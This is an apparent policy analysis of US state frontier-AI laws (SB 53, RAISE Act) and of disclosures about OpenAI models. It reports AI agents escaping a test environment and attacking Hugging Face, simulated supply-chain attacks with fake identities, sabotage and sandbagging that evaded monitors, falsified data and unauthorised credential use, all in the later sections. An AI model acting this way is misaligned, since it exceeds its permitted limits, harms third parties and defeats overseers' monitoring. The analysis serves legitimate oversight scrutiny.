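The broad reading of "foreseeable" is more convincing. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the word with the wording of an earlier version of New York's bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A harm can be foreseeable without being probable. For example, a landlord can install smoke alarms because a fire is foreseeable, even though most buildings never burn down.

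The word "material" is a bigger obstacle. In securities cases, American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. A court that used that test here would need a probability that nobody has, and expert witnesses could disagree as widely as the hypothetical panels that guessed at the odds of an AI-assisted pandemic.

The question has mattered little so far because the largest developers already cover loss of control, as OpenAI does in its Frontier Governance Framework. If a developer left it out, the state would have to persuade a court that the risk was both foreseeable and material.

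### What developers must publish

SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later training by the developer. Developers of such models are "large frontier developers", and have further duties, if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| What the developer provides | Who must provide it | Recipient | When |
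|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report with basic facts | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at deployment |
| Summaries of risk assessments in that report | Large developers | The public | Before or at deployment |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
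| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The developer must follow its own framework, but the law does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards.

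That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the developer still writes the promise and can weaken it. The 30-day period for publishing changes makes this easier, because a developer could relax a rule, release a model under the new rule and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the model against a rule that no longer applied.

A transparency report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information can serve as the report.

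A company could probably meet these requirements in a few pages. It does not have to publish individual test scores, its safety margin or its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Signatories of the EU Code must give all three to the AI Office in their Model Report.

A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving outside testers access therefore does not trigger a report. Because the developer can publish the report when it releases the model, readers may have no chance to object beforehand.

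### What only the state sees

The summaries of risk from internal use matter most for misalignment, because that risk begins before a model is released. SB 53 exempts these summaries from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff who need to know the contents. Independent researchers therefore can't compare the summaries with a company's public claims.

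Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the office:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model and it kills or injures someone
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

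The last kind of incident is the only one that does not require actual harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

These reports are confidential too. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. Only a few companies train models this large, so to keep them anonymous, the office may have to leave out much of what happened.

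Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators can request that version later, but readers cannot verify the stated reason for a redaction.

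SB 53 partly makes up for this secrecy by protecting whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis, although companies often use outside specialists for safety testing.

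### Misleading statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

This exception matters for speculative risks because an honest assessment of them can easily be wrong. A company that called its misalignment risk "very low" after a serious investigation would probably have a good defence if an incident later proved it wrong, but not if its own staff had concluded that the risk was high.

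SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. A company with $20 billion in revenue would face the same limit, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600 million. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a long or repeated breach might lead to penalties above $1 million.

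SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act has the same computing threshold and deadline for transparency reports as California's law.

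| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public report on a new model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Confidential summary of internal risks | Every three months by default | Every three months |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No |

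New York's reporting period begins when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. The two states define critical safety incidents in much the same words, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. New York will therefore mostly receive reports of the same events as California, but sooner.

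New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. If "foreseeable" or "critical safety incident" proves too vague, the office may be able to clarify it without new legislation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will help pay for this oversight and that New York, like California, dropped outside audits from its final law.

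Illinois's law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could find contradictions between a company's test results and its public summary that a reader of the summary could not. But developers release new models every few months, so a yearly audit would often cover decisions the company had already carried out. And if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

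### The White House accord and federal efforts to override state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence". They promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee.

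The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. It could still encourage audits before Illinois requires them, and it applies to companies that might never have agreed to the same terms separately.

In December 2025 Trump also signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the federal government can challenge it in court, and Congress can override it. When supporters tried to add such an override to the annual defence bill in November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

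By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, Americans would depend largely on voluntary promises for information about catastrophic risks.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

Before SB 53 took effect, companies did not always publish the reports they had voluntarily promised, or publish them on time. In 2025, Google delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by three weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later, in August.

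SB 53 would probably have required Google to publish a report on the day it released its early version. Google called that version experimental, but ordinary users had access, so it would have been hard to argue that evaluation was the main purpose. xAI would have had the same deadline if Grok 4 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which seems likely.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model depends on how much computation was used to train it, so OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 would not have determined whether the model needed a report. OpenAI has not published the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.1, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish this figure. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a developer broke the law by not publishing a report.

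### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model had a system card. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes this as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said those safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified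 it in the system card.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and that its own experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, who had also criticised Anthropic's new policy, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

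The text of the framework better supports the critics' reading. In version 2, OpenAI requires those safeguards for large-scale internal use of a High model, without any condition about autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation makes practical sense, because a model that soon loses track of its task is less likely to do serious damage on its own. But if the company meant that, it could have amended the framework before the release.

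OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its decision. It could not rule out that the model had a dangerous level of hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, but there it relied on tests that found none. Taking the same precaution with autonomy would have required the extra safeguards.

The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about compliance, but it does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed by early December.

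Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low standard because a company can choose its own plan and revise it. The dispute partly confirms this, since it was about whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and the law would have allowed OpenAI to make a weaker one.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an August hearing that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned the details of the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

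Most of the definition seems to support Snow's conclusion, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is less clear. OpenAI's agents were taking a test designed to measure hacking, but according to KQED, nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers, so the exception for tests may not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

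New York's 72-hour deadline would not solve this problem, because its definition of an incident is so similar. A state that wants early warning would do better to require a report whenever an agent significantly breaks its operator's limits, the test NIST uses to define a control incident. This rule would produce more reports, many of them trivial, but it would not require agreement on how close an event came to catastrophe.

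California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and test environments and failed to follow its own policies. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

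These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, but the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Using these older laws helps the state because it does not need to prove that anyone risked 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and court orders to change OpenAI's conduct. A court order could matter much more than the penalties.

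The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all of them. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address misaligned behaviour, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

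If the figure of 80 is right, it is a strong argument for reporting smaller incidents. Regulators would learn more about loss of control from a pattern of escapes than from any single case, yet most of these events probably fell below California's threshold. The state obtained the figure through an investigation that began only after an attack on another company.

### Independent scores for disclosure

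Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure disclosure more systematically. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Alexander Wan and colleagues gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. The indicators covered topics such as training data, computing power, risks and a model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

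The index covers much more than catastrophic risk, so IBM's high score does not mean IBM explains loss of control better than Anthropic does. A company can gain points for describing its data suppliers and still publish little about whether its models evade oversight. The index also mostly measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was correct.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports examine the reasoning in much more depth, but they don't produce scores that readers can compare across companies. A useful audit of system cards would combine the two methods. An auditor could first give one point for each summary required by SB 53 that was complete and on time, then check a random sample of claims against the original test records. If a card contained 200 factual claims and 10 were wrong, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 66% chance of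 finding at least one error, and one who checked 50 would have about a 95% chance.

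## How OpenAI disclosed the risks of GPT-6 Astra before release

Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model, so outsiders can check it only afterwards. But OpenAI warned the public about the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in September 2026, before it had finished testing the model and 27 days before the rollout.

| | 7 August 2026 | 1 September | 3 September |
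|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conclusion | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra had reached Critical | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were good enough for release |
| Evidence published | No scores | A few test results | A system card |
| Outside testers named | None | None | At least five |
| Release plan | Slowed, with no date | "Soon", with the most advanced cyber functions for a small group | Rollout began, with those functions restricted |

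### A warning before the tests were finished

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after its experts agreed that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and hacking. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

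OpenAI published no scores, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model, commitments that outsiders could check later. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California's law would have required a public report only when OpenAI deployed Astra.

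OpenAI classified Astra as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent's biological rating a year earlier. This time the classification affected training as well as release, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. On 18 August, OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

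OpenAI attributed these pauses to both Astra's possible rating and the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the rating alone caused. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. Restarting was consistent with that promise only if the new security rules counted as the safeguards OpenAI had still to specify.

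### How the possibility became a finding

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was inconclusive because its training data probably included information about some of the flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently publicized flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

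The most important evidence came from experiments on real products, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in general terms. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke through the protections of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

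These experiments closely matched the definition of Critical, so they turned the possibility into a finding. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into such systems, so nobody had to infer from a score that it probably could.

The definition also requires success against "many" systems, however, and outside tests gave more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

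OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or given Astra different amounts of time and help; OpenAI let it direct up to 64 assistant agents. Test results also set only a lower bound on ability, so Astra's failures are weaker evidence than its successes. The Critical rating is therefore reasonable, but OpenAI still had to judge how many systems count as "many".

The finding is about what Astra can do and doesn't measure how likely someone is to use it for a catastrophic attack, so the risk of such an attack is still speculative in the sense used here.

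As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in its biological rating because the model passed the warning level on three of four tests. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused many of the rest. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct in case Astra could have answered those questions, which raised the score to 90%, above the experts' 80%. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might eventually change the rating, which gives outsiders some idea of what could end it.

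### The restricted release

When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It planned to let a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber functions first. Approved customers would then get access through Daybreak, its programme for security work.

The version for everyone else refuses to write demonstration attacks (The Next Web, 2026), and businesses can use it only if an administrator turns it on. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the models into forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra's remaining 8.5% is too high for refusals to be the only safeguard, so OpenAI also uses separate systems that monitor for misuse and can stop the work. OpenAI warned that these systems would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security.

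The system card describes work by five outside organisations. Irregular tested the model's hacking abilities, and SecureBio tested its abilities in biology. Gray Swan studied whether hidden instructions could hijack the model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for misaligned behaviour. This outside testing largely kept the promise of 7 August, but the public saw the results only on the day the rollout began.

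### Better behaviour, but harder to monitor

OpenAI released the card with a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven points about the launch. Two of them are that Astra is better aligned than Sol and that its "monitorability" has decreased, meaning monitoring systems are less able to detect when it misbehaves.

There is a lot of evidence for the first claim:

| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
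|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a research task (Apollo Research's test) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

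OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke bad behaviour and ran several without its usual safeguards, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The coding simulation is closer to ordinary use because it replayed 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra received 34 serious flags, including one for using a credential without authorisation and reading private messages. At that rate, a company that gave Astra 100,000 such tasks a day would see about 63 serious flags daily.

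However, the evidence on monitorability suggests that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that contains less evidence of what it is doing, and it is better at controlling that reasoning. In one test, researchers gave models harmless instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for Sol and 2% for the older GPT-5.5.

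When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. A stricter monitor that could see everything Astra did caught nearly all the sabotage, but OpenAI had built it with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so tasks that require such reasoning should be harder to conceal.

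Reduced monitorability also weakens some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by using a monitor to judge the model's chain of thought. Astra received less than half as many flags as Sol, but the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely, because several other tests measured what Astra did and also found an improvement. But the true improvement could well be smaller than the difference in flags suggests.

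In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which had only three days with the model, found the same suspicion in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

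OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, six days after release, to explain more fully that a lack of observed failures does not mean a model is reliable in other settings. That explanation would have helped early readers more than later ones.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about both risks, but the framework required it to act only on the cyber results. Astra met the definition of Critical, so OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards. For monitorability, OpenAI promised only that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it did not specify the limit. The overview also did not place Astra in any of the loss-of-control tiers from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, although the second tier covers models that can reliably evade monitoring of their written reasoning.

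### The UK institute's simulated attacks

Before release, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. In some runs, without being asked, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on), created fake identities and tried to win the simulated developers' trust.

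Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often asked permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra's rate is higher than either rate in the system card, so AISI probably used a different set of runs.

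Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes read the clues correctly. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, which AISI was still studying. But other developers' models had mistaken real systems for fake ones. AISI's *Incident Report* also describes a case, discovered in July 2026, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

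The attacks described in the report of 28 September were already public. OpenAI had summarised them in the system card on release day, and the security company Socket had written about them by 8 September, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But OpenAI left them out of the shorter safety overview, and its summary in the card did not compare Astra with Sol on this test.

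Publishing the comparison on 3 September would have made the claim that Astra is "better aligned" look less general, because Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of staying within bounds but worse on AISI's. It would also have given customers a prominent reason to state clearly whether an agent may use the internet, since a more explicit rule made the attacks about 30 times rarer. It would probably not have stopped the release, because OpenAI already knew that Astra sometimes made these attacks and had no threshold for misalignment that such a result could cross.

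### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that alignment results can stop a release even without a formal threshold, but outsiders do not know which result was bad enough to stop this one.

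System cards normally help the public learn about a model's risks, but developers issue them for models they release. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an October card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but nothing for GPT-6.1 Astra between 7 October and 9 November. The public may therefore learn the least about the models that most concern their developers.

OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases could help, because it would apply to a frontier training run whether or not the model is released. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training, so a developer would have to explain why its system is safe enough to build and to release.

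A safety case for the large training run that OpenAI restarted in August might have begun with the claim that the run would cause no serious harm outside the company. Three further claims could support it:

- The agents cannot reach the internet. OpenAI could test this by having other strong models try to escape.
- If an agent escapes, monitors will alert people in time to stop it. Testers could plant misbehaviour and count how often the monitors miss it.
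- The model is unlikely to try to escape. The tests of off-limits systems would provide some evidence.

Reduced monitorability would weaken the second claim, so OpenAI would have to strengthen the other two or wait. The safety overview instead lists better alignment and worse monitorability as separate points, and readers have to work out how one affects the other.

A safety case can still be wrong, particularly if the same people write and approve it. It also does little for the public if the company keeps it private. OpenAI could publish a summary and let an outside reviewer see the rest, much as Anthropic has done with its risk reports.

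### GPT-6 Cyber and the price of early warning

On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model. It rated the model Critical, one level above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI said that, besides the Firefox flaws described earlier, the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. CNA reported that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes, and would offer the model to more approved customers within weeks.

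A Critical rating therefore no longer prevents OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI released Astra widely with restrictions on what it would do, and gave a small group of customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which let them do much more. The second approach depends on how well OpenAI vets and monitors those customers.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to talk about dangerous hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems helps advertise it to companies that want to find their own weaknesses first. But the warning about Astra was not just marketing, since Irregular independently found a large increase in ability, and the pauses and extra monitoring were expensive. Given the commercial motive, it makes more sense to ask for outside tests than to dismiss the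 claim.

The warning of 7 August named no product or flaw, so it gave attackers very little information they could use. It might have made Astra a more attractive target for thieves, but OpenAI announced stronger protection for the model's weights at the same time. In the system card, OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into and the methods it had used, because some flaws might not have been fixed.

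The monitoring results are more sensitive. Somebody who wants to misuse Astra learns from them that monitors can miss things, but customers need the same information to supervise their own agents. For example, AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in some long simulated hacking runs, which a company would need to know if it relied on those summaries to catch misbehaviour. General findings like this are worth publishing if developers leave out the methods that worked.

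Defenders could not do much with the August warning either. A hospital that read it would have learned that better automated hacking was coming, but not which of its systems to fix. OpenAI's private reports to software makers were more useful for that. The public warning was useful mainly because it put OpenAI's promises on record before the company had decided to release the model.

OpenAI could have used the month better. It published its most detailed evidence on release day, after it had decided to release Astra. If it had published the system card two weeks before the rollout, its corrections of 9 September would probably have come before most people could use Astra, and outside researchers could have asked about the UK attacks while OpenAI could still change its plans. A two-week delay is a real disadvantage in a competitive market, but OpenAI had just accepted one of the same length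 to secure its training systems.
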